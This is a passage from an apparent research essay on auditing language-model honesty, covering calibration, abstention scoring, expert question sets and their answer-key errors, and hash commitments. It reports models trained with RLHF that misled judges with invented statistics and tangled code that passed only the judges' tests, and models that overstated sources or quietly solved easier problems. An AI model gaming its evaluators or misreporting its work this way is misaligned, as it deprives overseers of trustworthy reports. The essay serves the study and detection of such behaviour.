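Developers considering a pretrained model as the reference will find "calibrated" used in another sense. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which show that the probabilities it assigned to multiple-choice options were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. These are probabilities of producing an answer, and a model that is calibrated in this sense can still assert falsehoods. If it has no idea when someone's birthday is and spreads its probability evenly over the year, it will name a date and nearly always be wrong. Kalai and colleagues argue that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a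 pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors. An overseer needs the model to say when it is guessing, and well-calibrated option probabilities don't guarantee that.

### When declining pays

A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive to guess. Suppose a right answer earns 1, no answer earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t), where *t* is a threshold that the auditor chooses. A model with a probability *p* of being right expects

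**p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)**

from answering. This is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to **p > t**. The model should answer if its confidence exceeds the threshold and decline if it doesn't. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1, 0.75 a penalty of 3, and 0.9 a penalty of 9.

On a scale from −1 to 1, a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, so the penalty is 1 and the threshold is 50%. That threshold may suit a quiz, but it is far too low for advice on drug doses, because a model that is 55% confident still gains on average by answering.

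Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a benchmark that works this way, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics and a scale stretched to run from −100 to 100. In the current edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has 46 despite the highest accuracy, 68%. The published figures imply that Claude answers about 22% of the questions wrongly, and that Gemini gets about 59% right and only 5% wrong. With a penalty of 3, the same answers would give Claude about 2 and Gemini a score in the mid-40s. (Claude might decline more often if it knew that errors cost that much.)

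Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all replies that were not correct. Gemini 4 Argon's rate of 4% therefore doesn't mean that 4% of its answers are wrong.

The threshold rule and the Brier score are closely related. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has the model state a confidence *p*, counts it as declining whenever *p* is below the threshold, and averages the reward over many thresholds. The average is simplest with the rescaled marks in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), where a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one −t. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, a right answer earns p − p²/2 and a wrong one −p²/2. Each equals half the score the model would get from 1 point for a right answer, or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier loss. A single stated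 confidence shows what the model ought to do at every threshold, so it is more useful to an auditor than a single decision to answer or decline.

### Whether models follow the threshold

Kalai and colleagues (2026) recommend telling the model how its answers will be marked, which they call an *open rubric*. They tested four models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) on SimpleQA with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four still scored below zero, so each would have done better to decline every question.

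They also tried a simple remedy, in which the model answers twice and declines to answer if its answers disagree. Under ordinary marking, this reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer tracking accuracy would drop it. When the penalties were stated, it improved every model's score.

In other tests, models respond less to the stakes. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), the prompt states the penalty and tells the model to use its confidence in deciding whether to answer, but the model must work out the threshold itself. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes RiskEval, a study of the same question, in which models declined about equally often whatever the penalty. Applying the right threshold to their stated confidence afterwards raised their scores. The paper also cites a test in which GPT-4o was told to use a threshold of 10% but still declined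 47% of the questions.

A model can also decline questions it would have answered correctly. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) first made Qwen 80B choose among four options, and it got 65.8% right. When it could decline, it got 40.1% right and 16.1% wrong and declined the rest. Right answers fell by nearly 26 points and wrong ones by 18, which would lower its average score from 0.32 to 0.24 if a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and declining 0. The model still declined less often when it was more confident, and an extra 0.1 of confidence cut the odds of declining by about 36%.

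An auditor can't infer a model's confidence from its decision to answer alone. A model that answers when it should decline may be overstating what it knows, or it may be bad at working out how confident it must be to answer under a given penalty. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* cites evidence for the second explanation. Models made better decisions about whether to answer when the task was split into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score.

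### Calibration on hard questions

Models remain poorly calibrated on difficult expert material, though a faulty answer key can exaggerate the problem. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts. After the corrections, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 40.4% to 48.2%, and its calibration error fell from 56 to 49 on a scale of 100. On the revised questions alone, the error fell from 74 to 45, which is still large.

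Results are better on some easier sets. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) ranked fifteen models by Brier score, and the best two did about as well as a human tester, at 0.102 to 0.105. Five did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random among four options and stating 25% confidence every time. On questions meant to be unknowable, models tended to state 25% confidence even when they were right far more often. *SciPredict* (2026) finds that models' confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy when they predict the results of scientific experiments, while human experts' ratings of which results were predictable tracked accuracy well.

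The hardest questions have no known answer. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on unproved conjectures from geometric analysis. The model had to pick a hundred, each with a chance of success that it put at 50% or more, and state its probability for every one. The researchers removed those that were already solved or badly stated, which left 87. The model's probabilities implied about 54 solutions, but it produced 9.

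The model's Brier score was 0.351. Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and saying 10% about 0.09, although nobody knew in advance that 10% was the right figure. The model was much better at ranking its answers by how likely they were to be correct than at estimating those likelihoods. Its AUROC was 0.714, though this is a rough estimate because there were only nine successes, some of them from closely related problems. The model solved 3 of the 8 problems it put at 80–89%, and 2 of the 42 it put at 50–59%. Khaitan and colleagues report that it repeatedly mistook a plausible reduction of the problem for a full proof, which is also how many of the First Proof attempts failed.

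### The Epistemic Honesty Quotient

Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, measure whether models decline to answer when they should. They wrote 3,000 questions whose answers should be unavailable to the model, 750 of each of four kinds. The questions ask about people, places or works that don't exist, about events after the model's training data end, about obscure but true facts, or about a value the researchers blacked out of a supplied document.

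A program sorts each reply into declined, hedged, plainly right or plainly wrong. In a second turn, the model states its confidence from 0 to 100. The *Epistemic Honesty Quotient* combines three scores:

- restraint, the share of replies that decline or hedge (weight 0.30)
- avoidance of falsehood, or 1 minus the share of plainly wrong replies (0.45)
- calibration, or 1 minus the calibration error on plain answers only (0.25)

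Fourteen models from seven families entered the main analysis, with totals from 0.31 for GPT-4o mini to 0.81 for Claude 5 Sonnet. Models with similar totals can behave quite differently, and so can models with similar calibration:

| Model | Restraint | Calibration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
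| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.41 |

Across the panel, calibration correlated only weakly with restraint (0.33) and with avoidance of falsehood (0.42). Both 95% intervals include zero but extend to about 0.7, so a sample of fourteen models is too small to rule out a fairly strong link. A model that often says "I don't know" may still give untrustworthy confidence figures when it does answer.

The total has a serious weakness as a measure of honesty. A model that refused everything would get full marks for restraint and for avoiding falsehood, though its calibration and total would be undefined. Şenol and colleagues check for blanket refusal on only one of the four kinds of question, the document questions. The models declined to answer 96.6% of these when the value was missing and answered 99.2% correctly once it was restored. The obscure facts weren't always too hard for the models either,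 as they gave plain, correct answers to 23.6% of those questions.

Half of the questions have no correct answer the model could give. On these, the calibration score is 1 minus the model's average confidence in its false answers, so it doesn't measure whether the model is more confident when it is right.

The sorting program also makes mistakes. On 560 replies that people had labelled too, its restraint scores were 0.139 too low on average, and its errors differed between the Claude models and the rest. With the human labels, the four Claude models still ranked highest, but the order changed. The researchers excluded any reply where the model had reasoned first, so the results may not apply to models that reason before answering.

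A model's stated confidence may not measure what the auditor asked for. The prompt told models to report 0 if they gave no answer, but the share of refusals that came with a 0 ranged from 7% to 80%, depending on the model. Many of the others came with a 1, and some with figures such as 95%, apparently because the model was confident in its decision to decline. An auditor who read that 95% as confidence in an answer would mistake a misunderstanding of the instruction for gross overconfidence.

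### Whether miscalibration is dishonest

Şenol and colleagues treat honesty as making claims in proportion to one's justification for them. On that view, a model that says it is 90% sure but is right 60% of the time is epistemically dishonest, whatever it believes. There is a practical case for this view, because the overseer is misled to the same degree whether or not the model believes its stated confidence.

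The objection is that a model can misjudge itself without misreporting. Khaitan and colleagues note that human mathematicians also misjudge which problems they can solve, and spend years on some of them. We wouldn't call them liars for that. If honesty means saying what one believes, an overconfident model that reports its confidence faithfully is honest but wrong about its own ability. Calling this dishonesty would make the measure depend on accuracy, which it was supposed to exclude.

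The second view is better suited to an audit, mainly because the two faults need different remedies. The overconfidence of an average answer has two parts:

**stated − share right = (stated − believed) + (believed − share right)**

A model's stated confidence can exceed its accuracy because it misreports its real confidence, because it misjudges how often it is right, or both. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on average and is right 60% of the time. If its real confidence is 88%, misjudgement accounts for 28 of the 30 points. If its real confidence is 62%, misreporting accounts for 28. The Brier score and the calibration error are the same in both cases, so the auditor needs evidence about the model's real confidence to distinguish them.

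Belief elicitation, applied to confidence instead of facts, can help show whether a wrong confidence figure is a misreport or a misjudgement. If the model gives a hesitant customer and a neutral colleague the same answer, but states 90% confidence to the customer and 60% to the colleague, at least one figure is a misreport. If it states 90% to both, misjudgement is more likely, although a model that exaggerates to everyone would produce the same result.

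The instructions in the conjecture study called for a hundred problems with at least a 50% chance of success. This gave the model a reason to write 50% or more even if its estimate was lower, and nearly half of its figures fell between 50% and 59%. Asking for a probability on each problem in a fresh conversation, with no minimum, would show how much of the overconfidence came from the instructions.

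A model's behaviour can provide a second estimate of its confidence. An auditor can see how often the model gives the same answer on repeated tries, or which of several problems it chooses to attempt when errors are penalised. If it claims 95% confidence but won't answer at a stated threshold of 70%, its claim and its behaviour are inconsistent. Models follow thresholds badly, so the auditor should first check that the model can correctly decide whether to answer when someone else supplies the probability.

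It also helps to compare questions that the overseer can check with equally hard questions that only the auditor can check. A model that sincerely misjudges itself has no obvious reason to be more overconfident on the second kind. If it is more overconfident there, and the gap persists when the subject and wording change, that is evidence of the kind of misreporting that matters most in a reference model.

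The KL penalty will tend to preserve either fault. But overseers can correct for consistent misjudgement. If answers given with 90% confidence are right 60% of the time, overseers can treat 90% confidence as 60%, as long as the new questions resemble the old ones. They can't do this with a model whose exaggeration depends on who is asking and whether anyone can check.

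## Questions whose answers only experts know

To find out whether a model exaggerates more when nobody can check it, an auditor needs questions the overseer can't answer. The auditor can confirm this by measuring whether specialists agree when they answer separately, and whether capable outsiders fail even with plenty of time and a search engine. If outsiders can reach the answer, so can the overseer. If specialists disagree, the outsiders may have failed only because the question has no clear answer, and an auditor who trusts the question writer's answer will blame models for errors they didn't make.

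### Building GPQA

Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) took both measurements for *GPQA*, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The letters stand for "Google-proof Q&A", with "graduate-level" in front. The contributors had doctorates or were working towards them, and could earn bonuses for questions that other experts got right and outsiders got wrong. Each question went through five steps:

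1. A writer drafted the question with four options, and explained why one was right and the others wrong.
2. Another expert in the same field answered it, read the explanation and suggested changes.
3. The writer revised the question.
4. A further expert in the field answered the new version.
5. Three outsiders, with similar training in a different field, tried to answer it. They could use anything on the web except AI assistants, and they spent more than half an hour per question on average.

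The experts chose the writer's answer 65% of the time, or 74% leaving out clear mistakes they recognised after reading the explanation. The outsiders chose it 34% of the time, and GPT-4, then the strongest model available, 39%. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. If people guess at random whenever they don't know, the outsiders found about 12% of the answers and the experts between 53% and 65%.

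That is a wide gap, but the experts' score is low for an auditor who wants ground truth. Rein and colleagues therefore also published Diamond, a stricter selection of 198 questions. Both experts had to answer each question correctly (with some allowance for a slip that the expert later acknowledged), and at most one of the three outsiders could do so. But three people are a small sample, and a question that half of all such outsiders could answer would still have an even chance of meeting the outsider condition. So although Diamond as a whole is hard for outsiders, some of its questions may not be.

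Rein and colleagues built the set for research on *scalable oversight*, or how to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge unaided. Such an experiment, like an honesty audit, needs a stand-in for the overseer who cannot find the answer, and an experimenter who knows it and can tell whether the stand-in was misled.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, measured difficulty by testing AI models instead of people. Nearly 1,000 contributors wrote questions in over a hundred subjects, and the organisers tested each draft on several models, including GPT-4o and o1. A short-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. After more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions went on to reviewers with graduate degrees,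 and 2,500 made the final set.

The organisers looked for questions that models got right with a search tool and wrong without one, then inspected these by hand and removed those whose answers were easy to look up. No outsider spent half an hour on each question with a search engine, so there is no figure to compare with GPQA's 34%. Still, most overseers surely couldn't answer many of the questions, such as how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

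The evidence that specialists agree is also weaker, because reviewers mostly checked that a question followed the guidelines and did not have to verify the author's solution if that would take more than five minutes.

Like the second First Proof batch, the exam used questions chosen because models failed them. This is a drawback, because such questions are more likely to be ones on which the models of the day had no correct belief to hide.

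### When models know the answers

Models have since learned to answer many of these questions. When Humanity's Last Exam came out in January 2025, o1 answered 8% correctly. In February 2026, *HLE-Verified* reported scores of 40% for Gemini 3 Pro and 39% for Claude Opus 4.6 on the text-only questions, before any corrections. By then, leading developers were reporting scores above 90% on GPQA Diamond. Scores have also risen on FrontierMath, a collection of unpublished problems that the research organisation Epoch AI maintains. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 88% on its hardest tier, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026).

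A question set is *saturated* when the best models get nearly everything right. People who measure ability usually then move on to a harder set, but a saturated set is useful for auditing honesty because the models know most of the answers. A model that scores 95% when asked neutrally has a correct belief about almost every question, so an auditor can use almost every question to test whether it lies. GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA, which implies, after the same correction for guessing, that it knew fewer than one answer in five and had nothing to conceal on the rest.

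The non-experts who tested GPQA's questions could not use AI assistants, but an overseer in 2026 can. If the overseer has good reason to trust a second model that can answer a question correctly, that question is no longer one only experts can answer. The question is still as useful as before if only the audited model can answer it, because the overseer then depends on that model's honesty. Auditors therefore need to measure non-experts' accuracy again for each audit, giving them the tools its overseers have, except the audited model.

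Old public sets tend to become less useful for an audit, because other models catch up and the answers spread.

### Wrong answers in the key

In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, using one of its agents together with independent specialists. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted around 30% of the official answers and supported around 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation.

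The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* points to the few minutes that reviewers spent on each question. Ríos points to the rule that models had to fail each question. Simple arithmetic shows how much damage this rule can do.

Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong answer in the key, and models can solve 80% of the other 950. The rule removes the 760 they solve and keeps 190. It also keeps nearly all of the 50, because a model that gives the correct answer doesn't match the key and is marked wrong. The share of questions with a wrong answer in the key rises from 5% to 21%. If the models could solve only 20% of the sound questions, it would rise only to about 6%. In the real exam, the rule rejected about four in five attempts, though contributors may have tried several versions of the same question.

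Phan and colleagues audited the exam themselves before releasing it. They gave a sample of 200 questions to expert reviewers, let the question writers answer objections, removed or revised the kinds of questions that had caused problems, and repeated the process on 200 more. They estimated a final expert disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public set. After FutureHouse's criticism, they also reviewed a selection of biology, chemistry and health questions and found disagreement on about 18%. Counting every question that at least one reviewer disputed raises the 18% to 25%, which is close to FutureHouse's figure. Much of the gap between this review and FutureHouse's audit may therefore come from how each settled disagreements.

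Phan and colleagues argue reasonably against relying on a single dissenting reviewer. Sometimes only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the question. Some answers come from the contributors' own experiments and appear nowhere in the literature. Some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option, which a reviewer looking for a perfect answer may reject. This is a better defence of the exam as a test of ability than as an audit set, because specialists cannot be said to agree on an answer that only its author can vouch for, even if it is true.

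### A corrected exam

*HLE-Verified*, by researchers at Alibaba, re-examined all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists judged the question, the answer and the worked solution separately, frontier models attempted each question up to eight times, and in-house experts decided whether to accept it. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. When a question looked repairable, two teams independently proposed corrections and the in-house experts settled on a final version. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The in-house experts could not establish whether the other 689 were sound.

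Many of the revisions affect only the worked solution, which isn't scored. A rough estimate from the models' scores is that the wording or answer changed in about a quarter of the text-only questions. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38 points on those questions (from 14% to 52%) and by 10 points on the whole text-only set, which implies that share if its accuracy on the other questions stayed the same. Most of the other models' scores give nearly the same estimate.

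One of the corrections shows how hard it can be to define a label error. In *speculative decoding*, a draft model proposes pieces of text and a target model accepts or rejects them. The question is what share the target should accept if both are the same model. The original answer was "less than 1", because graphics chips carry out the two models' calculations slightly differently. The corrected answer is exactly 1, which follows from the algorithm. The correction seems right for a question about theory, but an engineer who had watched the system run might well defend the old answer, and a model could give either one sincerely.

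The revision is imperfect as ground truth because the models' own attempts were part of the evidence, and Alibaba then scored several models including Qwen, which it develops. Experts made the final decisions, but an answer key corrected with help from models may still favour the answers that models give, so higher scores afterwards don't prove that the corrections are right. An honesty auditor should keep the candidate model away from the key altogether, since a model that helps to decide what counts as true could hide its own lies.

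### Epoch's correction of FrontierMath

Answer keys can contain errors even in mathematics, where they should be easiest to get right because a proof settles the answer. Expert mathematicians wrote FrontierMath's problems, and a typical one takes a researcher in the field several hours. Digital Applied reports that early human reviews found errors needing correction in about 5% of the problems.

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that a review with AI assistance had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, and that most of these flags were probably valid. Human reviewers then went through the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the update of 12 June addressed errors in 42%:

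| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 (the hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

Not all of the 42% of problems that contain errors have wrong answers in the key. Digital Applied found that all the models' scores rose after the correction, but their ranking stayed broadly the same. A test can apparently contain many errors without much effect on how it ranks models. But that many errors would make an honesty audit for a rare behaviour unreliable, because the errors may outnumber the instances of that behaviour.

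The gap between 5% and 42% is also a reason to worry about any answer key that a few experts have checked by looking over a sample. Careful people approved these problems more than once, and only a reviewer that could attempt all of them at length found most of the errors.

### Label errors and the lie rate

If 5% of the labels on 1,000 questions are wrong, a model that knows every answer and always gives it will disagree with the answer key on 50 questions. A second model that also knows every answer but lies on 1% of the questions will lie on 10. The auditor will therefore mark the honest model wrong five times as often as the second model lies.

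The second model tells the truth on 99% of the 950 sound questions, so it scores about 940, compared with 950 for the honest model. Only about one in six of the second model's roughly 60 wrong marks comes from a lie.

Wrong labels in the answer key account for a larger share of a model's wrong marks as models improve. If a model answers 60% of the sound questions correctly, it makes 380 real mistakes, and wrong labels account for about 12% of its wrong marks. If it answers 99% correctly, it makes about 10 real mistakes, and wrong labels account for 84%. On a saturated question set, most of a model's apparent remaining errors may be errors in the answer key.

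The harm from a wrong label in the answer key depends on how the auditor uses the key. A wrong label does little harm when the auditor compares a neutral answer with one given under pressure. An honest model that knows the correct answer gives it both times. The auditor counts only questions where the model's neutral answer matches the key, so they exclude this one. The auditor would falsely accuse the model only if it agreed with the wrong label when asked neutrally and then changed its answer under pressure.

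However, the comparison cannot catch a model that conceals the truth in both conditions, so the auditor must rely on the answer key alone to detect it. An honest model produces the same pattern when the key is wrong, because it gives the same answer twice and the key marks both as incorrect. Label errors therefore do the most damage in the cases for which the auditor sought held-back answers.

An auditor should not accuse a model of lying based on the answer key alone. For each suspicious answer, specialists can compare the key's answer with the model's without knowing which is which. They should also check a random sample of questions on which the model and the key agree. If they check only disagreements, they will correct the key's errors except those the model shares, which will bias the key towards the model's answers. The auditor should drop questions that the specialists still cannot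 settle, because losing them harms an audit less than a 5% error rate in the key does when the audit is trying to measure lies at a rate of 1%.

### Solutions with the mistake marked

Even a correct answer key is of little use for checking a long argument. It can show that the conclusion is wrong, but not where the reasoning failed, and an argument that reaches the right conclusion through a false step still gets full marks.

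If an expert explains which step of a proof fails and why, the auditor can ask the model a more specific question than if they knew only that the proof failed. For example, Paul Nelson commented that ChatGPT's attempt at the second First Proof problem relied on a function that doesn't exist. An auditor can ask the model, in a fresh conversation that doesn't involve the proof, whether such a function exists in the simplest case. If the model answers no, its proof relied on a claim that it rejects elsewhere, which is evidence of dishonesty. If it answers yes, it was probably just mistaken.

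*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents five collections of solutions with expert annotations, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the invented language Lojban. One collection extends GPQA Diamond with a correct step-by-step solution and a flawed one for each question, both written by experts. Recchia and colleagues gave models one solution at a time and asked them to judge whether it was correct and, if not, to identify the first error.

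The best model at judging whether the GPQA solutions were correct had an F1 score of 0.80, where 1 is perfect and both misses and false alarms lower the score. The best result for identifying the error was 69%. GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling flawed solutions from sound ones, but clearly worse at finding the flaw. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably do better at both tasks.

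Asking a model to describe the mistake in a solution is harder than asking whether the solution is correct, and it gives an honesty audit better evidence of what the model knows. If half the solutions are flawed, a model that guesses will classify half of them correctly, so a correct verdict is weak evidence of knowledge. A model is much less likely to describe the right mistake in a ten-step argument by luck. If it explains the mistake to a neutral colleague and then assures a customer that the solution is sound, lucky guessing is not a plausible explanation for the first answer.

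Recchia and colleagues also tested models on arguments that reached the right verdict about a computer program for the wrong reasons. The best model found the flaw in 40% of cases, compared with a human expert baseline of 26%. An auditor who checked only the verdict would pass every one of these arguments. Expert-written solutions can have the same problem. Among the mathematics questions that *HLE-Verified* did not accept at its first stage, about 60% of the final answers were valid, but about 66% of the worked solutions were invalid. An auditor therefore can't assume that the question writer's own solution reliably shows where a model went wrong.

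Annotations, like other labels, contain errors. When Recchia and colleagues gave o3 both solutions to each GPQA question and told it which was flawed, it still matched their annotation of the first error only 79% of the time. On a set of medical questions chosen because they were hard for models, a single clinician identified the same error as the reference annotations in 34% of cases, compared with 80% for the best model. Several clinicians had contributed to those annotations, and another clinician working alone evidently could not replace them.

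Caution is also needed because many of the flaws were planted deliberately, and a person may plant different sorts of errors from those a deceptive model would use. A Claude model decided whether two descriptions referred to the same error, and it may have favoured certain ways of describing one. A specialist should make that comparison before anyone accuses a model of lying.

### Judges who did not have the key

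In a 2024 experiment on misleading answers, Wen and colleagues used judges who had relevant experience but no access to the answer key. Thirty-five native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged answers to questions about long stories. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged programs.

Three to five readers with no time limit supplied the answer key for each story question. The key for each programming problem was a set of tests, 34 on average. Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions for each task and collected answers from a model before and after RLHF. They did not tell the judges which version an answer came from, showed each judge a question only once, and paid more for correct judgments.

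Two of the three training set-ups used the stories, each with a different reward model. One reward model imitated people's judgments of answers and supporting arguments. The other was based on the votes of Chatbot Arena users, who compare two models' replies and pick the better one. The third set-up used the programs, and its reward depended on passing the two easiest tests. This imitated the judges, who in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

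| Set-up | Judges' errors, before → after RLHF (%) | Wrong answers accepted, before → after RLHF (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Stories, general reward | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programs | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, the judges were wrong more often than chance. They had not become careless, since those assessing programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds, against 540 for the earlier model's) and wrote slightly more tests.

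The judges' comments and the models' answers suggest how the trained models won approval. On the stories, the models invented statistics and quotations and argued more consistently for wrong answers. On the programs, they wrote code so tangled that the judges had to rely on tests instead of reading it. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the judge's first test.

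Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding answers that matched the true answer key. The models' answers became more accurate, and the remaining wrong ones misled judges far less often. This is evidence that the problem came from basing the reward on imperfect judgments, not from reinforcement learning itself.

Critics in ICLR Blogposts later found that the model could not see most of the relevant text during the story training, which weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces this effect on the stories. This flaw doesn't change how the judges responded to the answers they saw, and missing stories cannot explain the result for programs. But the original models had only about seven billion parameters, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

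With the answer key, Wen and colleagues could tell that the judges were accepting false answers, but not whether the models knew the answers were false. They tried a detector that reads a model's activations. The same type of detector had separated good from bad code almost perfectly in a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but on their own models it did little better than chance. The detector may have been too weak, or the models may never have seen the relevant part of the story, in which case they would have had no belief about the answer to detect. To distinguish these explanations, an auditor repeating the experiment would give the model the full text, ask each question again without a judge to persuade, and count as possible lies only the wrong answers that the model then corrects.

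## Proofs and findings that have not been released

Unreleased answers usually come from a mathematician with a finished proof or a laboratory with a finished experiment. Unlike answers that only experts know, they can't have been in a model's training data, so a model that gets one right either worked it out or found something very similar.

When answers are held back, outsiders have to trust the auditor more. If the auditor announces the correct answer only after seeing the model's reply, nobody else can tell whether the auditor changed the answer in between.

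### Fixing the answer beforehand

Cryptographers solve this problem with a *commitment*, a way to fix a message now and disclose it later. For example, they can publish an encrypted answer and release the key afterwards. Abouzaid and colleagues did something like this for the first batch of First Proof, encrypting their solutions on 5 February 2026 and releasing them on 13 February.

Another way is to publish a *hash*. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any file into a string of 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, a changed comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same string. The auditor proceeds as follows:

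1. Write down the answer and attach a long random string, the *salt*.
2. Compute SHA-256(salt + answer) and publish the result somewhere that an independent party records the date.
3. Put the question to the model and record its reply.
4. Publish the salt and the answer, so that anyone can recompute the hash and compare.

The salt matters when the answer is short. Without it, anyone could hash "yes" and "no" and see which one matches. If the answer were a whole number below a million, an ordinary computer could try every possibility in about a second. A random 128-bit salt multiplies the number of guesses needed by about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

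A hash is also slightly safer than encryption. With some ciphers, a dishonest sender can prepare two keys that decrypt the same file into different messages. The risk is remote for a five-page proof, but a salted hash removes it with no drawback.

A matching hash proves that the text existed on the recorded date and hasn't changed since. It doesn't prove that the answer is right, so an independent expert refereed each human solution in the second batch of First Proof before testing began. A hash also doesn't prove that the answer was kept from the developer. For that, the organisers relied on contributors' promises not to discuss their problems with AI systems, except under an arrangement that kept no data, and not to work for AI companies between March and September 2026.

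An auditor could also cheat by publishing one hash for "yes" and another for "no", then opening only the convenient one. To prevent this, the auditor should publish all the questions and hashes together and later open every hash.

Finally, the ideas behind an answer can already be in the literature without the question's author knowing. Tammy Kolda, who set problem 10 in the first batch, judged the best AI solution better than her own because it needed less computation. She then searched for its main idea and found it in a paper that was already online.

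### The first batch

Most of the ten problems were lemmas, smaller results used to prove a larger theorem. Each had a proof of about five pages or less. Abouzaid and colleagues tried roughly twenty questions on Gemini and ChatGPT, and kept only those that the models could restate correctly and for which they found no existing answer. The final trials used two prompts, one of which discouraged web searches. Both prompts told the model that the question had an answer and asked for a rigorous, complete one.

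The two correct proofs from these trials were for problems 9 and 10. ChatGPT declined problem 6, so the usual summary, that the models confidently offered proofs for all ten, can't be true of each model separately.

The organisers' notes on individual answers are more useful to an honesty auditor than the total. On problem 9, one answer was essentially correct, but in others the model claimed that the requested equations don't exist. In some attempts at problem 2, the model solved a much easier version whose answer is well known, and it acknowledged this in only some of them.

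That shows the model can notice the substitution, but not that it noticed when it gave no warning. An auditor could show the model one of its unlabelled proofs in a fresh conversation and ask whether the proof answers the question as posed. A "no" would be evidence that the model could have given the warning, though it wouldn't prove that the model was aware of the substitution while writing.

Problem 1 gives somewhat stronger evidence. ChatGPT quoted a note from the author's home page and claimed that the note contained a detailed proof, when it contained only a short sketch. The model had the source, so faulty recall of a paper from its training data can't explain the claim, though it may have misjudged what counts as detailed.

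The organisers invited everyone to try the problems, and OpenAI published its attempts on 14 February. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, listed six solutions as likely to be correct (problems 2, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10). OpenAI also published a list of five that leaves out problem 2. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* presents the list of five as the earlier one, but OpenAI's account of giving up on problem 2 suggests that the list of six came first. Pachocki called the effort a one-week "side-sprint" and admitted that the methodology "leaves a lot to be desired".

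The Sociable also reports that mathematicians worked alongside OpenAI's models. The organisers didn't check how independently each model had worked or formally grade the results. The episode is therefore poor evidence about the honesty of OpenAI's model. The public claims came from staff and the experts they consulted, who seem to have been sincerely wrong about problem 2.

### The second batch

The organisers ran every system themselves for the second batch, in June 2026. According to Nature, this was the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data, and formal grading by mathematicians. One entrant was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were *harnesses*, programs that call a model many times to divide up a problem, draft a solution and check it. Each system had up to 24 hours and no human help.

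Abouzaid and colleagues gave the solutions random animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, so that the referees wouldn't know which system had written them. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. To separate minor from major revisions, referees asked themselves whether they would trust a mathematician in the field to repair the error without checking the repair.

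The editors' decisions on the thirty-nine solutions add up as follows:

| System | Main model | Passed | Major revisions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| UCLA Moonshot | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Princeton Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 0 | 9 |

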